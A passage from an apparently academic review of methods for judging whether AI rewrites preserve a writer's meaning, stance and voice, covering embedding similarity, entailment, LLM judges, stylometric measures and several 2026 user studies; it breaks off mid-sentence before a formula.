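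Nearly every token in Rewrite C has an almost perfect match in the source, so precision stays close to 1. Deleting "not" lowers only recall, and only slightly, because "not" is one of more than twenty tokens in the average.

Whole-text embeddings are also poor at detecting reversed meaning. In *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations*, Truong, Verspoor and colleagues (2025) used MPNet, a strong general-purpose embedding model, to compare "Global warming is real" with other sentences. "Global warming is a hoax" scored 0.81, while "There is no doubt that global warming is real" scored 0.78. Embedding models learn what a word means from the words around it, and "real" and "hoax" appear in similar contexts. According to *Measuring Self-Rating Bias in LLM-Generated Survey Data* (2026), texts that express opposite feelings about the same subject typically get cosine similarities within 0.05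 to 0.10 of each other.

Long sentences make small changes even harder to detect. *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) gives an example sentence of almost fifty words about grants for Fulbright scholars. Changing "may be available" to "may very well be available" gave a similarity of 0.96. Negating one of the two versions raised the similarity to 0.98.

In *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals*, Frias (2026) audited a working AI system's check meant to stop rewritten instructions from drifting from the originals. The check used cosine similarity and caught none of the 56 instructions whose meaning Frias had changed to test it. One edit turned "Withhold the study drug" into "Administer the study drug" and scored 0.96. Instructions with changed meanings scored between 0.83 and 1.00 and faithful rewrites between 0.87 and 0.99, so the scores barely separated them.

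Weakened instructions were a worse case than negations. In one of Frias's two test sets, every instruction weakened from "must" to "should" scored closer to its original than any of the faithful rewrites did. The test sets were small, a model generated the short instructions in them, and Frias examined only one deployed system. Still, the result is worrying for anyone who wants a rewrite to keep their stance, which often depends on words like "must" and "should". *MindCopilot* (2026), a study of AI writing assistance, also found that a similarity score did not reflect the loss of "some studies suggest".

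More training can help a model detect negation. Truong and colleagues had GPT-3.5 write four negated and two hedged versions of each of 31,000 sentences. They trained MPNet to score the negated versions as less similar to the original and the hedged ones as more similar. The similarity between "real" and "hoax" fell from 0.81 to 0.39, and the average score on four negation tests rose from 32 to 54, though scores on general tests fell slightly. However, this training also teaches the model to match "I will probably go to school" with "I will go to school", which could make it worse at detecting a lost "probably".

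### Trained metrics

Trained metrics use examples to learn which differences people care about. One such metric, BLEURT, takes two texts and returns a score. Its developers took BERT, a 2018 language model, and trained it first on millions of artificially altered sentences and then on human ratings.

Lai and colleagues tested this approach on 80 sentences that eight systems had rewritten to be more formal or less formal. People rated how well the systems' rewrites and a human-written version kept the content. The human version ranked sixth out of nine. BLEU and BERTScore, comparing each rewrite with its source, both ranked it last because the human writers had changed more words than any of the systems. BLEURT ranked it sixth, as the raters did.

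BLEURT is still a similarity metric, though, and doesn't take the request as input. Lai and colleagues also found that metrics in general matched human judgments less closely in comparisons of only the best systems. That is a problem now that most models rewrite competently and the remaining errors are small.

A trained metric can also miss differences that matter. *From 'May' to 'Is'* (Belem, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested BERT-based models that score how certain a text sounds. The models gave uniformly high scores to texts written to differ in certainty, so the scores did little to distinguish a moderately confident claim from a very confident one.

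### Entailment in both directions

An entailment model estimates the probability that one text entails another. Write this probability as E(first → second). A faithful rewrite should score high in both directions, so one simple way to combine the two probabilities is to take the lower:

two-way entailment = min(E(source → rewrite), E(rewrite → source))

A perfect entailment model would rank the bus-lane rewrites correctly. "I'm not sure" and "I am not certain" entail each other, so Rewrite B would score high despite its different wording. Rewrite C would score low because neither it nor the original entails the other.

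The separate entailment scores also distinguish a strengthened claim from a weakened one, which a single similarity score can't do. For example, "the drug works" entails "the drug may work", but the reverse isn't true. If a rewrite drops "may", the rewrite still entails the source, but the source no longer entails the rewrite. If a rewrite adds "may", the source entails the rewrite, but the rewrite no longer entails the source.

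Shu and colleagues report both directions for their rewriting model, along with the edit ratio, which is the number of word changes divided by the length of the source. A low edit ratio with high entailment may mean that the model hardly changed anything, while a high edit ratio with low entailment suggests that it invented content. (Metrics such as SARI and GLEU, which try to reward good edits directly, belong to the question of scoring improvement.)

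Entailment models do not always apply the definition correctly. *Polarity Composition Hypothesis* (2026) tested whether seven open language models could judge statements with and without "did not" as true, false or undetermined, given an assumption. Three models got more than 85% right on every test. The other four scored below 60% when the assumption and the statement concerned different events. Frias tried replacing the failed similarity check with a dedicated entailment model. It ranked a faithful rewrite above a damaged one 83% of the time on the original examples, but only 53% of the time on examples written separately, about the same as guessing.

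Two-way entailment also ignores the request, so it penalises even a good summary for leaving things out.

### Question answering

QuestEval, originally a metric for summaries, generates questions, answers them once from the source and once from the rewrite, and compares the answers. For the bus-lane comment, one question might be "Who gets to work quicker?" The answer from the source is "my mum". If a rewrite changed this to "my dad", the mismatch would lower the score and show where the error is.

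The method can only find errors that its questions cover. The question "What would the writer keep?" has the same answer in Rewrite C as in the source, so QuestEval would miss the reversal unless another question asked how sure the writer is about the lane.

### LLM judges

An LLM judge can be shown the request along with the two texts. Pauli and colleagues told theirs that content unrelated to the requested style should stay the same. If the request was "make this formal", the judge should then accept a change from "mum" to "mother" but not the removal of "not".

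*PersonaFactory* had four models judge the same 100 rewrites, and they again differed in strictness. The strictest passed 78% of the rewrites for style, and the most lenient passed 93%. The models differed less on whether a rewrite preserved the user's intent.

Asking a model a narrower question can help. Belem and colleagues asked GPT-5.4-mini which of two texts stated its main finding with more certainty, without telling it which was the original. They asked twice, reversing the order because judges can favour whichever text comes first, and counted contradictory answers as a tie. They then gave 240 pairs to 129 people. The model's answers had a rank correlation of 0.47 with the average human answer, compared with 0.34 between a typical person's answers and the average of the others. The model was therefore a better guide to the average opinion than one person would be, but that average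 was itself rather uncertain because people didn't agree much (Krippendorff's alpha was about 0.25).

### Why the test data changed the ranking

Pauli and colleagues asked why similarity metrics did so well in earlier studies when they seemed logically unsuited to measuring content preservation. They compared eight metrics with human ratings of content preservation, using datasets from six earlier studies and 500 new samples. The table gives the correlations with human ratings for seven of the metrics, each of which compares the rewrite with its source.

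| Metric | Existing system outputs | Human-written rewrites | New samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 0.57 | 0.33 | −0.17 |
| METEOR | 0.56 | 0.33 | −0.07 |
| BERTScore | 0.69 | 0.45 | 0.11 |
| Cosine similarity | 0.62 | 0.46 | 0.01 |
| BLEURT | 0.68 | 0.45 | 0.29 |
| QuestEval | 0.41 | 0.23 | 0.21 |
| Llama 3 as judge | 0.64 | 0.59 | 0.82 |

On existing system outputs, BERTScore and BLEURT did better than the judge. On the new samples, the judge did far better than everything else, cosine similarity was no better than chance, and BLEU tended to score the worse rewrite higher.

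For the new samples, Pauli and colleagues rewrote each source twice. One rewrite changed the style a lot but kept the content. The other changed the style only slightly and stayed close to the original wording, but deliberately swapped a fact, left something out or invented a detail. Three people rated every sample on a five-point scale and agreed well (alpha 0.77). The pair of headlines about the Chinese and Brazilian presidents, described earlier, comes from this set.

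The new test set consists of texts like Rewrites B and C of the bus-lane comment. The wrong text is much closer to the source in wording than the faithful one, so a metric that rewards closeness scores the wrong one higher. The effect was strongest for changes of sentiment, where BLEU's correlation was −0.82 and the judge's was 0.80.

The older data probably had the opposite pattern. Pauli and colleagues suggest that when those systems did well, their output happened to stay close to the source, and when they failed, they garbled both the wording and the content. A metric that measures closeness to the source would then track preserved meaning even if it couldn't detect a content error. BERTScore's 0.69 may therefore reflect how those systems failed as much as how well it measures meaning.

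Pauli and colleagues conclude that a metric for content preservation must account for the requested change. They built one that does this with a small language model. The model estimates the probability of each word in the rewrite under three instructions: rewrite the source in the requested style, paraphrase it, or repeat it. The metric keeps the highest of the three probabilities for each word and averages the logarithms of these values over the whole text. A word that is unlikely under all three instructions is probably a content error. The metric had a correlation of 0.57 with human ratings on the new samples, well below the judge but far above BERTScore.

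The principle makes sense, but the experiment doesn't isolate it. Llama 3 was given the request, unlike the similarity metrics, but it was also a more capable language model. The study didn't test the same judge without the request, so it can't show how much the request contributed. The paper calls the judge Llama 3 70B, but the appendix names the much smaller 8B version, so it's unclear which one was used.

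The test set also has limits. GPT-4o-mini produced 400 of the 500 samples, and the researchers wrote the other 100 by hand. All the samples are short and designed to defeat similarity metrics. A planted error in a single sentence may be easier for a judge to detect than a slight change of emphasis in an essay. The judge did worse on the older Yelp reviews, where its correlation was 0.36 at best and fell to 0.17 with a differently worded prompt.

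Frias's study suggests that this kind of test makes embeddings look worse than they are. For each of 20 sentences, Frias compared rewrites whose wording was close to the original with rewrites whose wording was distant from it. Some kept the meaning and others reversed it. When Frias used only the close reversals and the distant faithful versions, as in Pauli and colleagues' design, every reversal scored higher than every faithful version in 13 of 18 tests. But when reversals and faithful versions shared about the same proportion of words with the source, the two best embedding models ranked the faithful version higher 79% to 90% of the time. Other models, including the one in the deployed check, did little better than chance. Pauli and colleagues' new dataset probably understates what similarity metrics can do, although the older datasets probably overstate it.

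Like inconsistent human raters, a metric that judges single rewrites poorly may still be useful for comparing systems. On Lai and colleagues' formality data, QuestEval's correlation with human ratings of individual rewrites was only 0.25. But when Pauli and colleagues used QuestEval to rank the eight systems, its rank correlation with the human ranking was 0.93.

### Longer texts and newer judges

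*Fantastic Metrics and How to Find Them* (Jangra and de Wynter, 2026) tested 32 metrics on longer texts in ten languages. Models had rewritten stories, reviews, news and encyclopedia articles in the style of another text. Three people rated each rewrite on several qualities, including factual accuracy, which mainly concerned invented content.

On this measure, the newest judges did only slightly better than simpler methods. Claude Opus 4.8 had a correlation of 0.48 with human ratings and GPT-5.5 had 0.45, while Gemma 4 12B, a small open model, reached 0.50. Plain edit distance reached 0.41, as did cosine similarity using LaBSE, an embedding model that had scored 0.01 on Pauli and colleagues' new samples. LaBSE's higher score here fits the earlier explanation, since these were ordinary model outputs and nobody had planted errors in the ones closest to the source.

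Most of the rewrites also had few factual errors. In four of the languages, between 84% and 94% got the best possible rating for factual accuracy or a related measure, which leaves little variation for any metric to predict. *Beyond Similarity* (2026) had the same problem when it compared a judge with people on 40 examples. The judges did better when Jangra and de Wynter looked only at about 250 pairs in which people clearly found one rewrite more accurate. On those pairs, agreement with people (kappa) was 0.84 for Opus, 0.88 for GPT-5.5 and 0.91 for Gemma, compared with about 0.75 for edit distance and LaBSE. So judges seem better at spotting serious fabrication, even in longer texts.

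These judges have more trouble detecting omissions. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, tested judges on clinical notes that software drafts from doctor-patient conversations. They made pairs of notes that were identical except for one error and checked whether the judge gave the flawed note a lower score. Guessing would succeed half the time. Across eight versions of the judge, the success rate was 79% to 94% for added or altered content and 50% to 63% for omissions. Fox and colleagues argue that omissions are harder to detect because, unlike added claims, they leave nothing in the note for the judge to check.

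Better wording, repeated votes and automatic prompt improvement didn't solve the problem. The judge did better when it first listed the facts in the conversation and then looked for each one in the note. This method caught 24.6% of the notes with omissions and wrongly flagged 2.7% of the complete ones. A single long prompt with the same steps caught 36.9% and wrongly flagged 6.2%. Both methods missed the omission when the note still mentioned the fact somewhere else.

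Turning a conversation into a note is different from improving a draft, and the eight judges had to answer without reasoning first. Fox and colleagues also run a commercial judge. But the problem probably isn't confined to medicine. They cite AbsenceBench, a 2025 test in which models were given both the original and the edited document and were still much worse at finding deletions than insertions. A judge could miss the loss of "for now" from the bus-lane comment for the same reason.

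*Beyond Single-shot Writing* (2026) uses a judge to check long research reports against a list of criteria before and after revision. A criterion that a report met before revision but not after counts as broken. Two of the researchers reviewed 30 such cases and agreed with at least 95% of the judge's verdicts. This supports the judge's accuracy when it reports a loss, but doesn't show how many losses it missed, because the researchers reviewed only the cases it had flagged.

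## How voice is measured

A rewrite can keep every claim in the source and still sound like someone else. Researchers measure this with methods from stylometry, the statistical study of writing style, which is best known for identifying who wrote disputed texts. Stylometry assumes that each person has stable and largely unconscious habits of language, according to Pronin and Kazartsev's *Rank-Turbulence Delta and Interpretable Approaches to Stylometric Delta Metrics* (2026). If researchers can use those habits to tell two authors apart, a rewrite that changes them has probably changed something about the author's voice.

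### Counting markers

The simplest method is to compare the source and the rewrite on features that a program can count. Common choices are contractions, first-person pronouns, sentence length and function words (grammatical words such as "the", "of" and "but"). Writers need function words whatever the topic, and few think about how often they use them.

Here are four markers for the bus-lane comment and two of its rewrites, counting each contraction as one word:

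| | Source | B: made formal | C: "not" deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contractions per 100 words | 9.1 | 0 | 9.5 |
| First-person words per 100 words | 13.6 | 11.1 | 14.3 |
| Letters per word | 3.4 | 4.5 | 3.4 |
| Words in the sentence | 22 | 27 | 21 |

The markers correctly put Rewrite C very close to the source and Rewrite B much further away, since C keeps the writer's voice even though it reverses a claim. But the second row is slightly misleading. Rewrite B has the same three first-person words as the source ("I", "my" and "I") and scores lower only because it is longer.

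van Nuenen's 13 markers also include commas, dashes, emotion words and several measures of how varied the vocabulary is. One of these, MTLD, is the average number of words that go by before repetition brings the share of different words down to 72%. Teachers tend to like a varied vocabulary, but a rise in MTLD isn't an improvement for someone whose voice depends on saying the same plain word three times.

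Markers are easy to interpret, because a writer can see that a model removed their contractions and can put them back. But someone has to choose which markers to measure, and averages hide patterns. A text that alternates between sentences of 4 and 30 words has the same average sentence length as one in which every sentence has 17 words, even though their rhythms differ.

### Burrows's Delta

Burrows's Delta, which John F. Burrows introduced in the early 2000s, combines many word counts into one distance between two texts. It starts with the most frequent words in a collection, which are mostly function words. Burrows used the top 150 in verse by 25 English Restoration poets, according to *Testing Burrows's 'Delta'*.

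The next step is to convert each word's frequency in a text into a z-score, which measures how unusual that frequency is for the collection:

z = (frequency in the text − average frequency in the collection) ÷ standard deviation

The standard deviation is the typical spread of the word's frequency from text to text. Delta is the average gap between the two texts' z-scores over all n words:

Delta = (|z₁ − z₁′| + |z₂ − z₂′| + … + |zₙ − zₙ′|) ÷ n

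Suppose a model rewrites a text by Maya, and we want to know whether the result is closer to Maya's usual writing or to Leo's. With only three words, the invented frequencies per 100 words might be as follows, with z-scores in brackets:

| Word | Average | Standard deviation | Maya | Leo | Rewrite |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| the | 5.0 | 1.0 | 4.0 (−1) | 6.0 (+1) | 5.5 (+0.5) |
| but | 0.6 | 0.2 | 1.0 (+2) | 0.5 (−0.5) | 0.5 (−0.5) |
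| so | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.8 (+2) | 0.5 (+0.5) | 0.3 (−0.5) |

The rewrite's distance from Maya is (1.5 + 2.5 + 2.5) ÷ 3 = 2.17, and from Leo it is (0.5 + 0 + 1) ÷ 3 = 0.5. Delta would therefore attribute the rewrite to Leo, even though he had no part in writing it.

The z-scores stop the most common words from dominating. In raw frequencies, Maya and the rewrite differ three times as much on "the" as on "but", though the difference on "but" is more unusual because most people use it at about the same rate. Evert, Proisl and colleagues found in *Towards a better understanding of Burrows's Delta in literary authorship attribution* (2015) that without this step, words outside roughly the 100 most frequent had almost no effect. With it, a variant called Cosine Delta, which compares the direction of the two lists of z-scores, correctly grouped most of a set of 75 novels by their 25 authors. This worked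 in English, French and German.

Pronin and Kazartsev show how to split the distance into each word's contribution. In the example, "but" and "so" account for 77% of the distance between Maya's writing and the rewrite, so Maya would know to restore those words first.

One of the method's two limits that matter for rewriting is the type of text it can compare. Stein and Argamon (2006), in *A Mathematical Explanation of Burrows's Delta*, point out that subtracting one z-score from another cancels out the collection's average, leaving only the difference in frequency divided by the standard deviation. They conclude that Delta suits only texts of the same well-defined type. Comparing a polished work email with the writer's diary would partly measure the difference between emails and diaries.

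The other limit is text length. Evert and colleagues used whole novels, and van Nuenen cites a recommendation of 2,500 to 5,000 words. The personal stories in van Nuenen's study average 244 words. In a text that short, one extra "but" raises the word's frequency by 0.4 per 100 words, which is two standard deviations in the example above.

### Style embeddings

A style embedding model learns from examples which features distinguish authors, so researchers don't have to list them. It trains on texts by known authors and adjusts its embeddings so that texts by the same person end up close together and texts by different people end up further apart. LUAR, a widely used style embedding model from 2021, was trained on Reddit posts. To compare two texts, a program computes the cosine similarity of their style embeddings.

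The usual test of an embedding is whether it can pick out an author. *Can You Make It Sound Like You?* (Baumler, Bao and colleagues, 2026) ran this test on short personal texts by 81 people, each of whom had written two without help. For each text, the program had to find the same person's other text among 81 candidates. The best of six embeddings, a version of LUAR, ranked the right text first 45% of the time, compared with 1.2% for guessing, and put it in the top eight 83% of the time. The weakest ranked it first 23% of the time.

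Some of this success may come from recognising topics. A Reddit user who always writes about gardening is easy to identify without any knowledge of their style. *STEB* (Rivera Soto, Wegmann and Aggazzotti, 2026) compared 40 models on 96 datasets and found that none came first on everything. Some of the datasets tested whether a model could tell if two passages had the same author. The version of LUAR that Baumler and colleagues used scored 87 on the easiest of these, where topic could help, and 61 on the hardest, where topic gave no clue (50 is guessing and 100 is perfect). CISR, trained to match texts by the same author on different topics, scored 66 on the hardest but did worse than LUAR on the easiest.

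A rewrite has the same topic as its source, so an embedding that responds to topic will make the voice look better preserved than it is. It's safer to compare the rewrite with other texts by the same author, as Baumler and colleagues did.

Asking a language model to recognise the author isn't obviously better. In a small test by Rivera Soto and colleagues, another version of LUAR ranked the right author first 83% of the time and OpenAI's GPT-5.2, since superseded, did so 59% of the time. (Rivera Soto was also one of LUAR's developers.)

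It is less clear whether scores based on style embeddings match readers' judgments. In the AuthorMix study, Thillainathan and colleagues found no significant correlation (0.10) between such a score and raters' choices about style. But the raters hardly agreed with each other, so no metric could have matched them closely.

### What these methods miss

A text can have an author's markers without having the author's voice. In *Measuring Embedding Sensitivity to Authorial Style in French* (2026), researchers trained a program to distinguish Proust, Céline and Yourcenar by short runs of characters, and it correctly identified the author of 97% of genuine passages it hadn't seen. Three language models then rewrote descriptions of a Paris bus journey in each author's style. The program assigned 66% of these 864 imitations to the intended author, twice the rate expected from guessing. A rewriting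 model could similarly get a good score for voice by adding contractions and dashes at the writer's usual rate.

Humour is hard to measure. One of Baumler and colleagues' participants, editing an apology for shouting at a friend in a restaurant, added regret for "causing a bit of a scene in the restaurant to put it mildly". The joke depends on the contrast between "a bit of a scene" and the shouting. The participant's edits raised the letter's LUAR similarity to their own writing by 0.20, but they also switched to British spelling and loosened the punctuation, so we can't tell from the score whether the joke made any difference.

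Style embeddings are better at detecting broken rules, but they can't distinguish deliberate choices from accidents. Another participant added two lines to an AI draft, with the typo "anotjer" and no space after two of the commas. The draft's similarity to their own writing rose from 0.57 to 0.80, then fell to 0.70 when the researchers corrected the typo and the spacing. The participant's unaided writing had no space after any of its six commas, so the missing spaces are a habit and a good clue to who wrote the text. The participant may like how this looks, or may never have noticed it. If they asked a model to fix the punctuation, a lower score would reflect a change they wanted.

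None of these methods measures what a writer chooses to notice, which is also part of how they come across. If a rewrite of the bus-lane comment changed "my mum gets to work quicker" to "my bus gets to town quicker", all four markers in the earlier table would stay the same. A check of meaning would detect that the mother was missing, but would count this as one lost fact, even though she is the only detail the comment gives about the writer's life.

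*Formalizing Style in Personal Narratives* (2025) defines style by the choices that convey a subjective experience. But it treats these choices as independent of what the text describes, so a writer's decision to mention their mother would not count as style.

### What three models did to 300 stories

The 300 stories in van Nuenen's study include Reddit posts, written recollections and transcripts of spoken accounts. Three leading models of early 2026 rewrote each story once with each of the three prompts described earlier, which produced 2,700 rewrites.

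When the prompt asked for an improved story with the same meaning, all three models moved all 13 markers in the same direction. The table gives eight of them, averaged over the models:

| Marker | Change | Effect size (d) |
|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary variety (MTLD) | +53% | +1.59 |
| Word length | +8.5% | +1.50 |
| Commas | +67% | +1.40 |
| Function words | −8.4% | −1.13 |
| Dashes | +326% | +1.12 |
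| First-person pronouns | −8.6% | −0.57 |
| Contractions | −31% | −0.48 |
| Sentence length | +7.1% | +0.33 |

Percentages and effect sizes rank the changes differently. Average word length rose by only 8.5%, but that is large compared with how much it normally varies between texts. Dashes increased by 326% from a very low starting point, though the share of stories with at least one dash rose from 26% to 72%.

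Van Nuenen's effect sizes aren't all comparable. For contractions, first-person pronouns and emotion words, van Nuenen divided the average change by the spread of the individual changes. For the other markers, the divisor was the spread of the texts. An average over all 13 markers therefore mixes two scales and is best treated as a rough summary.

One story about a break-up ends "I'm so lost and hurt and I can't stop crying." GPT-5.4 changed this to "I feel so lost and hurt, and I cannot stop crying." The facts are the same, and the rewrites generally scored high for similarity of meaning, but the new version sounds calmer, which doesn't fit the writer's distress.

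Five other markers measure how the narrator relates to the events. Among these, phrases such as "looking back" became more common in the rewrites (d = 0.49), as did abstract nouns (d = 0.58), while words such as "because" became rarer (d = −0.47). The narrators sounded more as if they had already made sense of what happened, and they explained it less.

GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro merged sentences, leaving four or five fewer per story, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 added nine. Van Nuenen chose the 13 markers from earlier research on style, so they show a shared tendency in those features, not in every aspect of writing. GPT-5.4 made contractions rarer in the transcripts of speech but slightly more common in the written recollections, which had fewer to begin with. That looks more like a shift towards a middle level of formality than a general tendency to remove contractions.

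Asking the models to preserve the author's voice and emotional tone helped somewhat. The average effect size fell 32%, from 1.11 to 0.76, but 85% of the markers still moved in the same direction as before. The average was 1.16 when the prompt only said to rewrite the story, so the word "improve" did not cause the changes.

The choice of model mattered more than the instruction to preserve the voice. Without that instruction, GPT-5.4 changed the markers less (0.60) than Claude (0.93) or Gemini (0.97) did with it.

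Contrary to the general trend, GPT-5.4 and Claude used slightly more contractions than the writers had, and shorter sentences, when asked to preserve the voice. They seem to have produced a generally informal voice instead of keeping each writer's own. The instruction did little to protect first-person pronouns and function words, whose effect sizes fell by only about 10% to 15%.

Claude's rewrites also became more alike when the prompt mentioned voice. In one story, the narrator messages a stranger who seems upset and afterwards feels "nothing but the purest form of happiness". Claude, told to keep the author's voice, rewrote this as "Not proud, not accomplished—just genuinely, quietly happy." The new sentence is more literary, and it sounds like many others Claude writes.

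### Matching rewrites to their sources

van Nuenen also tested whether a program could match each rewrite to its source from style alone. For each rewrite, the program looked for the most similar of the 300 source texts, using word length and statistics about short runs of characters. It found the right one for 14.3% of GPT-5.4's rewrites, 1.7% of Claude's and 1.0% of Gemini's, compared with 0.3% for guessing.

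A check with word-based features gave 15.7%, 2.3% and 0.3%. According to the article's supplement, these features were summaries, such as the proportion of function words and the variety of vocabulary. The article calls the check Burrows's Delta, but Delta compares the frequency of each common word separately, so this was a cruder test.

These low numbers don't prove that the differences between writers have disappeared, because matching to the nearest source also fails if a model lengthens everyone's words by a similar amount. Similarly, if everyone wore the same 20 cm platform shoes, most attempts to match them to their recorded heights would be wrong, even though the tall people would still be taller than the short ones.

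The differences also shrank, but apparently not by enough to explain such poor matching. Claude's rewrites varied less than the sources on 78% of 58 features, but the overall scatter of the texts fell by only 9%. Malik and Awan's program still often recognised the right blogger after a professional-sounding rewrite. They used a different model and different texts, but their result suggests that a rewrite can differ greatly from its source and still carry traces of its author.

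### Writers who edited AI drafts

Baumler and colleagues asked whether writers would notice the change or mind it, which none of the work above reveals. Their 81 participants each chose six personal writing tasks, such as wedding vows, a eulogy or an apology, and did some of them without help. For the others, participants supplied details, OpenAI's o4-mini wrote a draft of about 150 words, and participants edited it to sound like themselves.

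On tasks where participants gave personal style the highest importance, editing raised the drafts' average LUAR similarity to the participants' own unaided writing from about 0.51 to 0.56 and lowered their similarity to AI-generated text from about 0.73 to 0.69. The drafts moved more towards each participant's own style than towards other people's, so the edits did more than make them sound generally human. But the edited drafts were still much closer to AI writing than to the participants' own.

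Even two unaided texts by the same person wouldn't have a similarity of 1, especially when one is a eulogy and the other is a set of vows, so a score of 0.56 doesn't mean that 44% of the voice is missing. The participants' own writing also came from different tasks, so the scores may understate how much the edited texts sounded like them.

Participants nonetheless rated the edited texts as just as representative of their personal style as what they had written alone (the difference had an effect size of 0.01, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.17 to 0.19). Their ratings were positively but weakly correlated with LUAR scores (0.24). When asked how they would like to do such writing in future, 58 chose editing an AI draft, 20 chose writing alone and 3 chose using the AI's version as it was.

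### The gap between measured and felt voice

One explanation is that the metric detects a loss that writers miss. Participants removed some well-known signs of AI writing. They deleted 23% of the drafts' em dashes, and the edited texts had five times as many contractions. But they mostly overlooked less well-known signs. Words such as "exploring", "guiding" and "understanding" each appeared 20 to 50 times in the AI-generated text and at most once in the participants' unaided writing, which was about a third as long. In the drafts that participants could edit, each word appeared 15 to 30 times and was removed only twice.

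The edited texts by different people were more similar to each other than to their authors' own unaided writing. Individuals would not notice some of this loss, because someone who reads only their own vows can't know that dozens of other couples are promising much the same things in the same tone.

The other explanation is that the metric counts traces that don't matter to voice. A style embedding uses whatever helps identify an author, including missing spaces after commas, and gives no extra weight to what a person values about their writing. Participants also seemed happy with some conventional language. One participant added "She will forever be a part of our lives", which anyone could have written but may have been exactly what they wanted to say.

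In the University of Maryland article *When AI Writes for You, Can It Still Sound Like You?* (UMIACS, 2026), Baumler warns researchers against implying that a model "knows what you sound like better than you do".

The traces are probably real. Baumler and colleagues repeated the main comparisons with CISR, which depends less on topic than LUAR does, and the edited texts were again closer to AI writing, by an even larger margin. Even a reliable difference can be unimportant, though. The two embeddings also disagreed about some small groups. With CISR, the AI drafts started out closer to the style of white participants than to that of participants from ethnic minorities who wanted their identity to show in their writing. With LUAR, the opposite was true. Neither score is a safe basis for telling someone that their letter doesn't sound like them.

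The ratings have weaknesses too. The researchers told participants that a $3 bonus depended on keeping a consistent style throughout the study, although everyone got it. This gave participants a reason to say that the edited texts sounded like them. The letters also used invented details and no one was going to receive them, so an unnatural phrase had no consequences.

A text can also feel like yours without sounding like you. People who choose a greeting card with a printed verse may feel that it expresses them perfectly, though they would never have written it and their friends know that. If voice is what makes a text recognisably its author's, the author's approval doesn't show that the voice was preserved. The most direct test would be to show people who know the writer an edited text and an unaided one, and ask which sounds more like the writer. If they couldn't tell, the remaining traces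 would matter much less, at least to the people such letters are written for. Neither Baumler and colleagues nor van Nuenen tested readers.

The two studies also differ in who wrote the first draft. Baumler's participants edited a model's draft, so almost any change made the text more personal. They could compare the result only with the AI's version, not with what they would have written themselves. In van Nuenen's study, a model rewrote people's stories and removed some of their writing habits. People who ask an AI to polish their own draft are in this second situation. Because they have the original in front of them, they may notice more quickly what has been lost, so they may not share the satisfaction that Baumler and colleagues found.

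## What AI editing does to stance and argument

An AI rewrite can sound right to the person who wrote the original and still argue something slightly different. Two studies from 2026 looked for such changes. Abdulhai and colleagues studied essays, including drafts students wrote before ChatGPT existed. *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, by Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues, examined social media posts on subjects such as abortion and feminism.

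### Essays about money and happiness

Abdulhai and colleagues asked 100 people in the United States, all native English speakers, to write an essay on the question "Does money lead to happiness?" They randomly assigned 45 to write without AI and gave the other 55 a chat window with GPT-4o-mini to use however they liked.

Twenty-eight of those 55 were light users. Twelve of them refused to let the model write any of the essay, and the others mostly asked it for information or comments. The remaining 27 were heavy users, who had the model generate at least 40% of the text. Participants estimated these percentages themselves, and the researchers checked the estimates against the chat logs.

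Another model, GPT-4o, then classified each essay as for, against or neutral. The share of neutral essays was 68.9% higher among heavy users than in the control group, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.017). This is a relative increase, so a rise from 20% to 34%, for example, would fit it.

In their arguments, heavy users also relied more on statistics and expert opinion, while people writing alone drew more on personal experience. Heavy users' essays contained half as many pronouns and a third more adjectives. Both heavy users' essays printed in the paper cite the same 2010 study, in which Daniel Kahneman and Angus Deaton reported that happiness levels off at an income of about $75,000.

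Heavy users rated their essays as less creative than the control group rated theirs, and much less in their own voice (effect sizes of about 0.5 and 1.4, estimated from the test results). Yet the groups did not differ significantly in satisfaction, which doesn't prove they were equally satisfied, and they reported struggling about as much with the writing. In Baumler and colleagues' study, by contrast, participants thought their edited AI drafts sounded like them, but they had been told to edit the drafts until they did.

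The paper also compares human and AI peer reviews from ICLR 2026, a machine learning conference. It covers about 9,000 submissions, each with one human review and one that detection software classified as AI-written. Complaints about clarity were less than half as common in the AI reviews as in the human ones, while complaints about reproducibility were nearly twice as common. Scores were also slightly higher in the AI reviews, averaging 4.43 against 4.13. This suggests that evaluations written by models emphasize different things from those written by people, but it isn't evidence about editing.

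### Whether the AI made the essays neutral

The study randomly assigned access to the AI, but participants chose how much to use it. Abdulhai and colleagues say on the project's website that they split the AI group according to this choice. Splitting the group before analysing the results prevented them from choosing a dividing line to suit those results, but it doesn't make the groups comparable. People with no firm view about money may have been more willing to let the AI write the essay.

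The questionnaire before the task covered AI and writing habits but not money, so there is no record of what the heavy users thought about money beforehand. The paper's conclusion that AI-generated essays fail to convey users' actual opinions therefore goes further than the evidence.

The printed chat logs are another reason for doubt. One heavy user asked for an introduction arguing that people need money for basic needs but can't get true happiness from money alone. Another asked for an objective opening, then a subjective paragraph, then a passage that treated both fairly. Both users got the balanced essay they had asked for, so these aren't cases of an editor changing a writer's stance. However, the first user had begun by asking the model for ideas, so it may have influenced the thesis, and two people can't represent all 27.

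The paper's significance test compares only the heavy users with the control group. A fairer test would compare all 55 people who had access to the AI with the 45 who didn't. If the light users wrote neutral essays as often as the control group, the increase across all 55 would be about 34%, half the published figure. If the AI had no effect and the heavy users already had milder views, the light users would be less neutral than the control group, and there would be no difference between the 55 and the 45.

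The classification is also uncertain, because the paper doesn't report checking GPT-4o's labels against human readers. One control-group essay argues that money can lead to happiness when it meets basic needs. The first heavy user's essay argues that money is necessary for basic needs but insufficient for happiness. These positions are close, and a judge may label an essay neutral mainly because it presents the question as a many-sided debate.

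### Three models revise 86 student essays

People who ask an AI to improve a draft have usually taken a position already, so the second experiment is closer to their situation. Eighty-six university students wrote opinion pieces for or against self-driving cars in 2021, and each revised the essay after receiving comments from an expert. Abdulhai and colleagues later gave the first drafts to GPT-5-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and a Claude Haiku model, and compared the models' versions with the students' own revisions.

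They used five prompts. In four, the instruction was to revise the essay (the "general" prompt), revise it for grammar (the "grammar" prompt), finish it from the first paragraph, or expand it. The paper describes the fifth as a request for "minimal edits" that make only necessary corrections, but the prompt in the appendix is "Rewrite this essay and keep to a similar word count," which limits only the length.

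To measure the change in vocabulary, the researchers used the Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD), which compares how often each word occurs in two texts. Let P be a word's share of the draft, Q its share of the revision and M the average of the two. In its usual form, summed over all words, the measure is:

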